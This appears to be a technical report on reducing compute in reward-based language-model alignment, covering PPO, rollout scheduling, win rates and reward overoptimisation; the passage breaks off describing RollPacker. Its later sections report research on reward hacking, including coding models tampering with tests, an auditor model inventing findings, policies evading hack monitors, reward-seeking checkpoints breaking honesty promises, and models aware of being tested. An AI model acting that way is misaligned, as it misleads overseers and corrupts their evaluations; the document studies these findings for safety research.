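# Cutting the Compute Cost of Aligning Language Models with Rewards

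## How reward-based alignment works and where its compute goes

Reward-based alignment trains a language model on scores of its own writing. The model responds to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates the responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This happens late in a model's development. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that only continues the text it is given, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a list of similar questions. Instruction tuning on examples of questions with good answers teaches it to answer, and rewards then shape which answers it gives.

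The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores come from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI published for its InstructGPT models in 2022, which later systems elaborated on. The recipe has three steps: instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, collecting human comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

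The score can come from several sources. A *reward model*, trained on human comparisons, gives a response a single number. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess the response in writing, usually after some reasoning, which makes it slower. In mathematics and code, a *verifiable reward* can often come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches or a test passes. Most recent research on reducing the compute for this training uses verifiable rewards. The training loop is nearly the same in all these cases, but a program that compares two numbers uses almost no compute and is rarely wrong, while a model of human preferences uses more compute and makes more mistakes.

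Reinforcement learning no longer uses only a small amount of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from verifiable rewards, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

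### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for acting. Here, the rule is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is a response sampled from the policy during training. The term also refers to the phase of generating these responses.

In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model learns mathematics from automatic checkers on 80 GPUs. One step goes like this:

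1. **Sample.** 64 of the GPUs take 48 prompts and generate 16 responses to each, 768 in all. A response can run to about 14,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. **Score.** A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives +1 or −1. In preference training, a reward model would read the response at this point.
3. **Compute advantages.** The *advantage* is how much better a response scored than a baseline expected for the same prompt. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, the average score is −0.5, so each right response has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5 (before any rescaling).
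4. **Update.** The other 16 GPUs change the weights, making the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.
5. **Send the weights back.** The generating GPUs load the new policy, and the next prompts come in.

The loop has to generate text again and again because the policy keeps changing. Pretraining can go over a fixed pile of text. Here, the 768 responses came from a policy that the update has just replaced. Training on responses from the current policy is *on-policy*; training on those of an earlier or different one is *off-policy*, and brings complications of its own. (This particular study let generation and training overlap, so its data was slightly off-policy. Simpler, *synchronous* systems finish each phase before they begin the next.)

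For a synchronous system the time adds up simply. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, write it as

T_total = sum over all steps of (T_roll + T_rew + T_upd + T_sync),

with one term each for rollout, reward evaluation, the update and the transfer of weights. The number of steps in that sum isn't fixed. It depends on what the method generates and how much the policy learns from it, which will matter shortly.

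### The reward model, the KL penalty and PPO

Preference data consists of pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden quality r and that

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong affect training the most.

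As Lambert describes, a reward model is a language model whose final layer is replaced with a small linear layer that turns the internal state at the last token into one number. Because it processes the prompt and response in a single pass and generates no text, it takes much less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

The policy does not simply maximise this number. The standard objective is

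expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and the *KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. In practice the trainer takes a sampled response, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts β times the difference from the reward. With β = 0.05, a response whose log-probability has risen by 10 since the start loses half a point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. The reason for the leash is that the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and a policy that strays far enough can find text that scores well and is bad (*overoptimisation*). Training with automatic checkers has less need of it. Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes turn the penalty off entirely, as Khatri and colleagues did, and then there is no reference model to run.

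What remains is the update rule. In its basic form the change to the weights is proportional to the advantage times the gradient of the response's log-probability, and the noise in that estimate is the main trouble. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, deals with it in two ways. The first is a limit on how much one batch can move the policy. For each token PPO computes the *importance ratio* ρ, the probability under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that produced it, and it maximises

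min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

with A the advantage and ε often 0.2. Once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing.

The second is a *critic*, another network, usually as large as the policy, that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. Its prediction serves as the baseline, so advantages can differ from one token to the next. This brings PPO to four large models: the policy and the critic, which both train, and the reward model and the reference, which stay frozen. (Newer algorithms drop the critic and compare a response with others to the same prompt, as in step 3 above.)

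### Few operations, much time

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about 6N. Suppose that all four PPO models are the same size and that the trainer goes over each response once.

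| Work per response token | Operations |
|---|---|
| Policy generates the token | 2N |
| Reward model, reference and critic read it, once each | 6N |
| Policy trains on it | 6N |
| Critic trains on it | 6N |
| Total | 20N |

Generation is a tenth of the arithmetic. If operations were all that mattered, a report on cutting costs would hardly need to mention it.

A language model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory, but it does only a little arithmetic with them. Scoring and training start from a finished response, so they can process thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the weights. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training system built at the Chinese company Meituan, describes generation as limited by memory traffic and prompt processing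 as limited by the speed of arithmetic. Adding arithmetic power therefore does little to speed up generating a long response.

This example uses round numbers to estimate the size of the effect. Each model has 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per parameter. The chip is roughly in the class of an Nvidia H100, reading 3.2 terabytes a second and peaking at 10¹⁵ operations a second. It generates responses to 64 prompts in parallel, with an average length of 500 tokens and a maximum of 2,000. The example ignores the fact that four such models in training would not fit on one chip, and that generation also has to read stored intermediate results.

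- One reading of the weights moves 16 gigabytes and takes 5 milliseconds. It yields one token for each unfinished response. The longest response needs 2,000 readings, so the rollout takes 10 seconds.
- The other phases need 18N operations for each of the 32,000 tokens, or 4.6 × 10¹⁵. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that takes 11.5 seconds.

So a tenth of the operations takes 47% of the time. During the rollout, the chip runs at about 5% of its peak. That figure would be far lower without batching, which lets 64 responses share each reading at the start. Fewer responses share each reading as the short ones finish, until only a few long ones remain.

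A reasoning run with an automatic checker might do without the critic, the reference model and the reward model, which leaves only the 2N for generation and the 6N for training the policy. The rollout still takes 10 seconds, but the update takes under 4, so the rollout's share rises to 72%. Nearly all measured shares come from reasoning work, so a high share may reflect less computation elsewhere rather than slower generation.

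Hu and colleagues cite earlier systems papers that put the rollout phase at 50–80% of step time. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Hu and colleagues study long reasoning in mathematics and code, where the longest 1% of responses are more than ten times the median length. In a synchronous step, the rollout lasts until the longest response is finished.

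They also took their own measurements, which were lower. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, synchronously on 16 Ascend processors, using a method without a critic, and timed the first 60 steps. Prompt and response lengths followed production traffic from a Microsoft Azure service. Rollout took 49% of the average step, and 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning. They do not state what kind of reward they used.

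None of these figures is reported as coming from a run scored by a learned reward model, so generation's share in ordinary preference training is partly a guess. It should be lower because chat responses are shorter than mathematical proofs and PPO has three more models to run. A slow LLM judge would also lower the share by lengthening the scoring phase, but it would increase the total time.

Rollout's share of the step time limits the savings from faster generation. Doubling the speed of generation cuts the step time by about a quarter if rollout takes 49% of it, and by 45% if rollout takes 90%. A method that saves a lot of time in training on long proofs may therefore save much less in training a chat assistant.

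### Cost to target quality

Shortening each training step saves less compute if the policy then needs more steps. Suppose a run needs 1,000 steps of 100 seconds each. A new system halves the step time but trains on slightly outdated responses, so the policy needs 1,300 steps to reach the same quality. Total training time falls by 35%, not the 50% that a throughput test would show. If the policy never reaches the same quality, the shorter steps don't count as a saving.

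Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency by *cost to target quality*, the compute or time a method uses before it first reaches a stated level of quality. The unit has to be stated too, since a method can use fewer tokens and still take longer. A method can reduce its compute or time in two ways. It can make each rollout faster or less compute-intensive, through better scheduling, overlapping phases or faster decoding. It can also use fewer rollouts, for example by skipping prompts that the policy always or never gets right, since it learns nothing from them.

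A method may well make execution more efficient and improve learning per rollout, or gain on one and lose on the other, but researchers mostly don't check. Of the 80 methods that the survey compares, 50 have reported gains only in execution efficiency and 17 only in learning per rollout. Another has a claimed gain but no number, and just 12 have gains shown on both. The imbalance is greatest among the 32 methods that overlap generation with training or make better use of idle hardware. For 30 of them, there is no quantitative evidence about learning efficiency, although old responses could harm it. Developers measured the effect they had designed for, so the missing results don't mean that the 68 methods without gains shown on both fail on the unreported measure.

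Of the 29 methods in the survey with a measured gain in learning, 23 showed it on single-turn tasks with a checkable final answer, the setting least like preference training. The survey also found that speed-ups from different papers are hard to compare. The reported speed-up of HybridFlow, a widely used training framework, ranges from 1.53 to 20.57 times across its own configurations, a wider range than the gap between most pairs of competing methods.

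### Reaching a ceiling sooner, or raising it

A single target can mislead as well, because a method that gets to a modest level quickly may stop improving soon after. Khatri and colleagues studied this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained mostly on mathematics problems, scored by automatic checkers and without a KL penalty. Every 100 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 responses to each, and recorded the average pass rate. They tried out single design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then removed the ingredients one at a time in runs of 16,000. To the results they fitted the curve

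R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R_C is the pass rate after compute C, R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Lowering C_mid gets a run close to its ceiling with less compute. Raising B does the same past the halfway point, but neither changes the ceiling.

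The curve predicts well in this setting. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, it predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run followed the predicted path up to 100,000 GPU-hours. When fitted to the same data, a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Their fitted values for two batch sizes show why the distinction matters. With 768 responses per batch, A is 0.610, B is 1.92 and C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048 per batch, A is 0.645, B is 1.70 and C_mid is 10,909. Assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30 for both (an illustrative figure), one can solve the curve for the cost of reaching a given target:

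| Target pass rate | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5,300 GPU-hours | 19,300 GPU-hours |
| 0.60 | 14,900 GPU-hours | 33,300 GPU-hours |
| 0.63 | never | 67,200 GPU-hours |

The smaller batch is nearly four times cheaper for the first target and useless for the last. Anyone who had stopped both runs at 10,000 GPU-hours would have picked it without hesitation. (The middle row is shaky. Repeated runs moved the estimate of A by up to 0.015, and a target that close to the ceiling magnifies any error.)

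Most of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested affected speed more than the ceiling. When they removed ingredients from the finished recipe one at a time, nearly all of the variants ended within 0.02 of the same pass rate and differed mainly in how much compute they needed. This suggests that, at least with a checker, compute can be cut with little effect on the ceiling. Larger batches, longer responses and larger models did raise the ceiling. Llama-4 Scout, a much bigger model, had a fitted ceiling of 0.710 and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

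It is unclear how far this carries over to learned rewards. A pass rate on checked answers measures almost exactly what the developer wants, and the fitted curve can only rise and level off. When a policy is trained against a reward model, its score can keep rising while the quality that the score is meant to measure improves and then declines. A curve fitted to that score would give a precise estimate of the highest score the policy can reach, but not of the highest quality.

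## What equal alignment quality means

Developers of a faster training system often plot reward against hours for the old and new systems to show that the new one reaches the same reward in half the time. This is good evidence of equal quality when the reward comes from an automatic checker, but when it comes from a reward model, the plot shows only that both systems raised that model's score to the same level.

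The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises. The *gold reward* is a score that the developer trusts more and uses to judge whether the model improved, such as ratings by people or by a much larger reward model. The gold reward has to stay out of training because a policy trained on it can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

Suppose two policies each gain 1 point of proxy reward. One gains all of it by making fewer factual errors. The other gains 0.4 that way and 0.6 by writing longer, more confident answers, which this reward model overrates. A speed-up can cause a policy to gain reward the second way instead of the first, for example by changing which responses the policy learns from. If the speed-up is a smaller reward model, the reward curves with and without it aren't on the same scale.

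"Equal" also often means "nearly equal", and the last few percent of quality can take much of the compute. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) presents a method that extrapolates the final weights from a short early stretch of training, and reports a speed-up of up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of reasoning performance. On the previous section's curve for batches of 768, with the same assumed start of 0.30, an ordinary run of 16,000 GPU-hours ends at a pass rate of 0.601 and reaches 96% of that figure after 7,700 GPU-hours. Stopping there would count as a 2.1-fold speed-up, so a method that gives up some quality should be compared with an ordinary run that stops early. A reasoning score also doesn't measure whether the model still refuses what it should refuse.

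### Win rates

A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed opponent, such as the starting model or a well-known public one. Ties usually count as half. Win rates are easier to interpret than reward scores, but they can be skewed by judges' known tendency to prefer longer answers.

A *length-controlled* win rate corrects for this. The evaluator fits a model such as

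P(trained model wins) = σ(a + b × extra length)

to the judgements, and then reports σ(a), the win rate to expect if both responses were equally long. Say that a is 0.2, b is 0.4 per 100 tokens, and the trained model writes 150 tokens more than its opponent. The raw win rate is about 69% and the length-controlled one 55%. *Style-controlled* versions add terms for headings, lists and bold type. The correction can go too far, since some answers are better because they are longer, and it covers only the features that somebody thought to include. It makes sense to report both figures.

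Sampling error can also hide a real difference in quality. If two systems each win 62% of 500 prompts, the 95% margin on the difference between them is about 6 points either way, so a real loss of 5 points is still possible. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 4,500 prompts per system, or fewer if both answer the same prompts and the evaluator compares them prompt by prompt. A claim of equal quality should therefore state how large a loss the test could have missed.

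Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that reinforcement learning has no consistent statistical procedures and no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results, and that this is why researchers still use variants of PPO after a decade. On this view, every paper on an algorithm implicitly claims that its gains will transfer to some other problem, which a benchmark alone can't establish.

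### The same win rate at different distances

Even a precise gold win rate doesn't show how far the policy moved from the starting model. The usual remedy is to plot each checkpoint's gold win rate against its KL divergence from that model. In an invented example, runs A and B use the same reward model and each train for 10 hours. Run B's system is twice as fast, so it takes twice as many steps.

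| KL from the starting model | 5 | 12 | 25 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, gold win rate | 56% | 62% | – | – |
| Run B, gold win rate | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% |

Both runs end at 62%, but run B, which used the faster system, reached 62% in half the time, improved to 66% and then got worse. Comparing only the last checkpoints would make the faster system look useless, and comparing the proxy reward, which was still rising, would make run B look better than run A. More training would probably help run A and harm run B. The faster system is fine, but run B should have ended at a KL of 25.

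### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Mapping such a curve with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a model in place of the raters. This "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

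They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, in one of two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the weights alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

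- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how misleading the proxy becomes later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, so halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance the policy can move before the score starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is even more sensitive to β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

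Larger reward models had smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with reward-model size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger model was a later and higher peak, which a short test run would miss. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same ones didn't raise it.

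Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimise more than a 1.2-billion one. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. They caution that they tried only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL doesn't measure the same thing in different algorithms. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and a change to the policy that has nothing to do with the reward still adds KL. If a speed-up replaces the algorithm, plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a useful second check. They also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. The penalty worked much like stopping early, which suggests that a developer could drop both the penalty and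 the reference model and watch the gold score instead. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

The gold model and the proxies share an architecture and probably some errors, which their experiment can't detect. The experiment also doesn't measure any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. The policies were GPT-3 models, too weak to manipulate a reward model, and the paper cautions that its formulas may not hold for stronger policies.

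### Reward hacking and better rewards

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way, and notes that the documentation of recent frontier models still records it. A hack is a particular trick, unlike overoptimisation, which shows up as a smooth curve averaged over many prompts. Hacks can also succeed against a checker, as when a coding model tampers with the tests.

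Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation by itself, either by how concerning its findings were or with a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. An LLM judge that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust, but the researchers also had to mix in harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

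Developers sometimes add a monitor that detects hacks and lowers their reward. Hu, Ward and their co-authors point out that a policy can respond by hacking in ways that the monitor misses. A monitor used in training is therefore no longer a gold measure of hacking for evaluation. They propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to parameters that they remove after training, but so far they have tested this only on small models with simple monitors.

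Another defence is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their average score, or the lowest one, so that a response has to score well on all of them. Averaging cancels only independent errors, and models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes (all of them may overrate long responses). Still, running an ensemble takes fairly little extra compute. On the example chip of the previous section, where a step took 21.5 seconds, two extra reward models of the same size would add about 2.6 seconds, or 12%, if they fit in memory.

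### The same behaviour for different reasons

Two policies can also give the same answer to every test prompt but differ in what drives those answers. One may do what its developers intend, while the other does whatever it has learned its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, no gold score can distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the grader's preferences or another party's. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what each party prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader likes list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and the users like explicit loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy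 then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents describe both parties because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

As a check, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on.

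In one test, the model could either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to finish a task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Two policies from the same run can therefore differ greatly in how much their honesty depends on what they are told the grader rewards.

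All of the evidence comes from coding, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because the texts repeatedly mentioned honesty, so the documents did more than change what the model had learned about its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Although this was one person's course project, it is reason enough not to assume that every run has this side effect.

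According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. If a faster training recipe changes that awareness, a gold score could change while behaviour in use stays the same, or the reverse.

### How traits spread during training

Why would more training bring out a trait that nobody asked for? *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a simple model borrowed from population genetics. Because the size of an update depends on the advantage, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of responses, with average advantage Ā, gains weight in each batch by

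Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A rare behaviour spreads slowly even if the reward favours it, because few responses contain it.

If each response either shows a behaviour or doesn't, and showing it adds g standard deviations of reward, the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 2κη · g · π(1 − π) per batch. If the constants are set so that a behaviour that starts at 10% of responses reaches 50% after 100 batches, one that starts at 1% is still at 2% after 400 batches but reaches 38% after 800. Someone testing the model for safety after 400 batches would probably dismiss the 2% as noise.

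Across 318 training runs, the Beam researchers compared the reward gains they had predicted from the starting model with the actual gains. A behaviour's starting frequency combined with its reward advantage predicted how it later developed better than frequency alone. The comparison concerns what the reward scored, so it is weaker evidence about traits that nobody measured.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks changes in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind them, so that researchers can measure which pressure is responsible. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment,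 such as seeking reward. The intuition is that a trick for one environment is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking the dominant strategy even from a very low starting probability.

This complicates the usual advice to train on a wide range of prompts, but a prediction about which strategies spread doesn't establish that a given production run will produce a reward-seeker. The framework also works with the rates of traits, so someone has to name a trait and measure it before using the framework.

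### What the savings pay for

Whether reducing training compute helps or harms alignment depends largely on what the developer does with the compute saved. In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. The table applies this to their reinforcement learning formula, with α = 1 and two illustrative values of β, the lower of which represents a better reward model.

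| Steps, relative to the first run | KL | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 80 | 1.11 | 3.07 |

The β = 0.4 column gives reason to worry. Halving the compute per step and doubling the number of steps improves the policy the first time, but doing it again leaves the policy worse than at the start of the table. More steps are the easiest thing to add, since they need no new data and the proxy reward keeps rising, but they also give rare behaviours time to spread.

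The case for optimism is that the same money can move a run from one column to the other by paying for a larger reward model, slower but more robust comparisons like those of Rosu and Wang, or fresh labels on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. They derived this estimate from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

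Evaluation takes little time by comparison, at least when a model does the judging. On the example chip, generating 4,500 chat responses takes about 12 minutes, or 3% of a run of 1,000 steps. A developer who halved the training time could generate test responses at five checkpoints and still keep two thirds of the time saved, not counting the time needed to judge them. With a learned reward, these evaluations are probably the first thing to spend the saved time on, because without gold scores during training, nobody can tell whether the next doubling of steps belongs to the second row of the table or the third.

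## Batching and faster generation of responses

The rollout takes most of the time, and the example chip ran at only about 5% of its peak speed during it. The simplest remedy is to generate more responses at once. To write one token for each unfinished response, the chip takes 5 milliseconds to read the weights and, at 40% of peak speed, 0.04 milliseconds per response to do the arithmetic. It can do the arithmetic while it reads more weights, so extra responses add almost no time until there are about 125, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that, doubling the number of responses roughly doubles the time to write one token for each, so a larger batch saves no more time.

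Memory also limits how many responses a chip can generate at once. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token (the *KV cache*). In a typical model of this size, these take about 0.13 megabytes per token. An H100 has 64 gigabytes left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 490 responses of 1,000 tokens but only about 60 of 8,000. In practice, each response slows down gradually as the batch grows. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, found that a response in a batch of 256 grew half as fast as one generated alone, so the whole system produced 128 times as many tokens per second.

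Training usually samples several responses to each prompt, and these can share the prompt's part of the cache. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used generation engine, computes that part once for all the responses to a prompt. With 64 prompts of 500 tokens and 8 responses to each, sharing frees about 29 gigabytes for more responses. It saves little time directly, because the chip processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel. The cached results are valid only for the weights that produced them, so the engine has to discard them after every weight update.

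### Keeping the slots full

Suppose a generation batch has 64 slots, one per response, and that 63 of the responses are 1,000 tokens long and one is 8,000. The batch lasts 8,000 steps, and only the long response is running for the last 7,000. The batch has room for 64 × 8,000 = 512,000 tokens but produces only 63 × 1,000 + 8,000 = 71,000, or 14%.

With *continuous batching*, the engine gives a slot to the next response in the queue as soon as the previous one ends. Ten such sets, 640 responses in all, need 80,000 steps if the engine runs one set at a time. With continuous batching, they need 12,000 steps if the engine happens to start the ten long responses first, and 17,000 if it starts them last.

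Refilling works only while there is a queue, and the queue's length depends on the *training batch*, which is the number of responses used for one update. The training batch also determines how noisy the update is, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments it changed the ceiling. The *generation batch* is the number of responses a chip generates at once. Apart from tiny rounding differences, it has no effect on what the policy learns.

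A synchronous system must update the policy before generating another training batch. If such a system spread Khatri and colleagues' 768 responses over their 64 generating GPUs, each GPU would get 12, about a tenth of the number the example chip can generate together in almost no extra time. A larger training batch would use the spare capacity, but the policy would get fewer updates from the same number of responses.

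### Waiting for the longest response

A synchronous rollout can't finish before its longest response does, and it can't take less time than the total work divided by the number of engines. In the TAILROLL workloads, the longest response always set the limit, and the median step took 0.3–1.4% longer than that limit. A scheduler given every length in advance took within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time. Once the batch is fixed, sending responses to different chips therefore saves almost no time unless it makes the longest response run faster.

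Gholipour and colleagues attack the longest response in two ways. They move other responses off the engine that is writing it, so that it runs faster, and they stop it once enough other responses to the same prompt have finished. On Ascend 910C processors, with Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this cut the step time for long reasoning by 21–22% compared with the unmodified training system. The final training reward was similar or higher. (The workloads include AMC12 competition problems, whose answers a program can check.)

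Another option is to change which responses share a batch. Suppose there are 64 sets like the one above, each with one long response. Running them in turn without refilling takes 512,000 steps. Putting all 64 long responses in one batch and the short ones in the other 63 reduces the total to 71,000. But the system has to predict the lengths. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues describes systems that use a trained predictor, the lengths from the previous step, or one trial response per prompt. A trial response should be a decent guide. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that lengths had a standard deviation of 4,000–4,500 tokens across a whole batch, but typically less than 1,500 or 2,400, depending on the algorithm, among responses to the same prompt.

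APRIL itself requires no guessing. To train on 256 responses, 8 to each of 32 prompts, it starts 512 responses to 64 prompts. Once all 8 responses to each of 32 prompts are finished, it stops generating, trains on those and saves the unfinished text. In the next step, the updated policy continues the saved responses, called *partial rollouts*, before starting new ones. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier policies, which complicates the importance ratios, though no response spanned more than five policies.

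Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on math problems graded by a checker, using 8 AMD MI300 GPUs. APRIL generated 22.5% more tokens per second on average than the same system did when it waited for every response. The gain was 31–37% with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and 9–11% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO's gain was probably smaller because it already requests spare prompts. Generating 22.5% faster shortens a training step by about 17% if rollout takes 90% of the step, and by about 9% if it takes half.

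The reported accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was also 2.1 points higher on average. Two of the twelve comparisons, with gains of 8.2 and 12.8 points, account for most of that increase, and the other ten average 0.4. Some baseline runs began producing extremely long responses late in training, which may explain the two large gains. It's safer to read the result as no loss of accuracy than as an improvement.

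*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses carried-over responses in PPO with a learned reward model. It also sends each response to the reward model in chunks, so that the reward model processes one chunk while the policy generates the next. The reward model gives its score only after processing the whole response, so the score doesn't change. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Stack Exchange questions and 8 H200 GPUs, OPPO reached a reward of 4.17 in 2,300 minutes, while PPO in TRL, a common training library, took 4,300. With a 3-billion-parameter policy on 8 A100 GPUs, OPPO reached 5.12 in 5,200 minutes instead of 13,000.

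The reward curves were nearly identical at each step, which is reassuring about the optimisation. But Yan and colleagues measure quality with this proxy reward rather than a gold score.

### RollPacker's short and long rounds

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues combine oversampling with grouping by length, and never train on text from an older policy. Each update needs 128 prompts with 8 responses each.

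1. In a short round, the system starts 160 prompts with 10 responses each.
2. It keeps the first 8 responses to finish for each prompt, and the first 128 prompts to reach 8. It discards everything else.
3. The 32 prompts left over go into a queue, which holds 128 after four short rounds.
4. A long round then generates 8 new responses to each of those prompts, with no spares, and waits for all of them.

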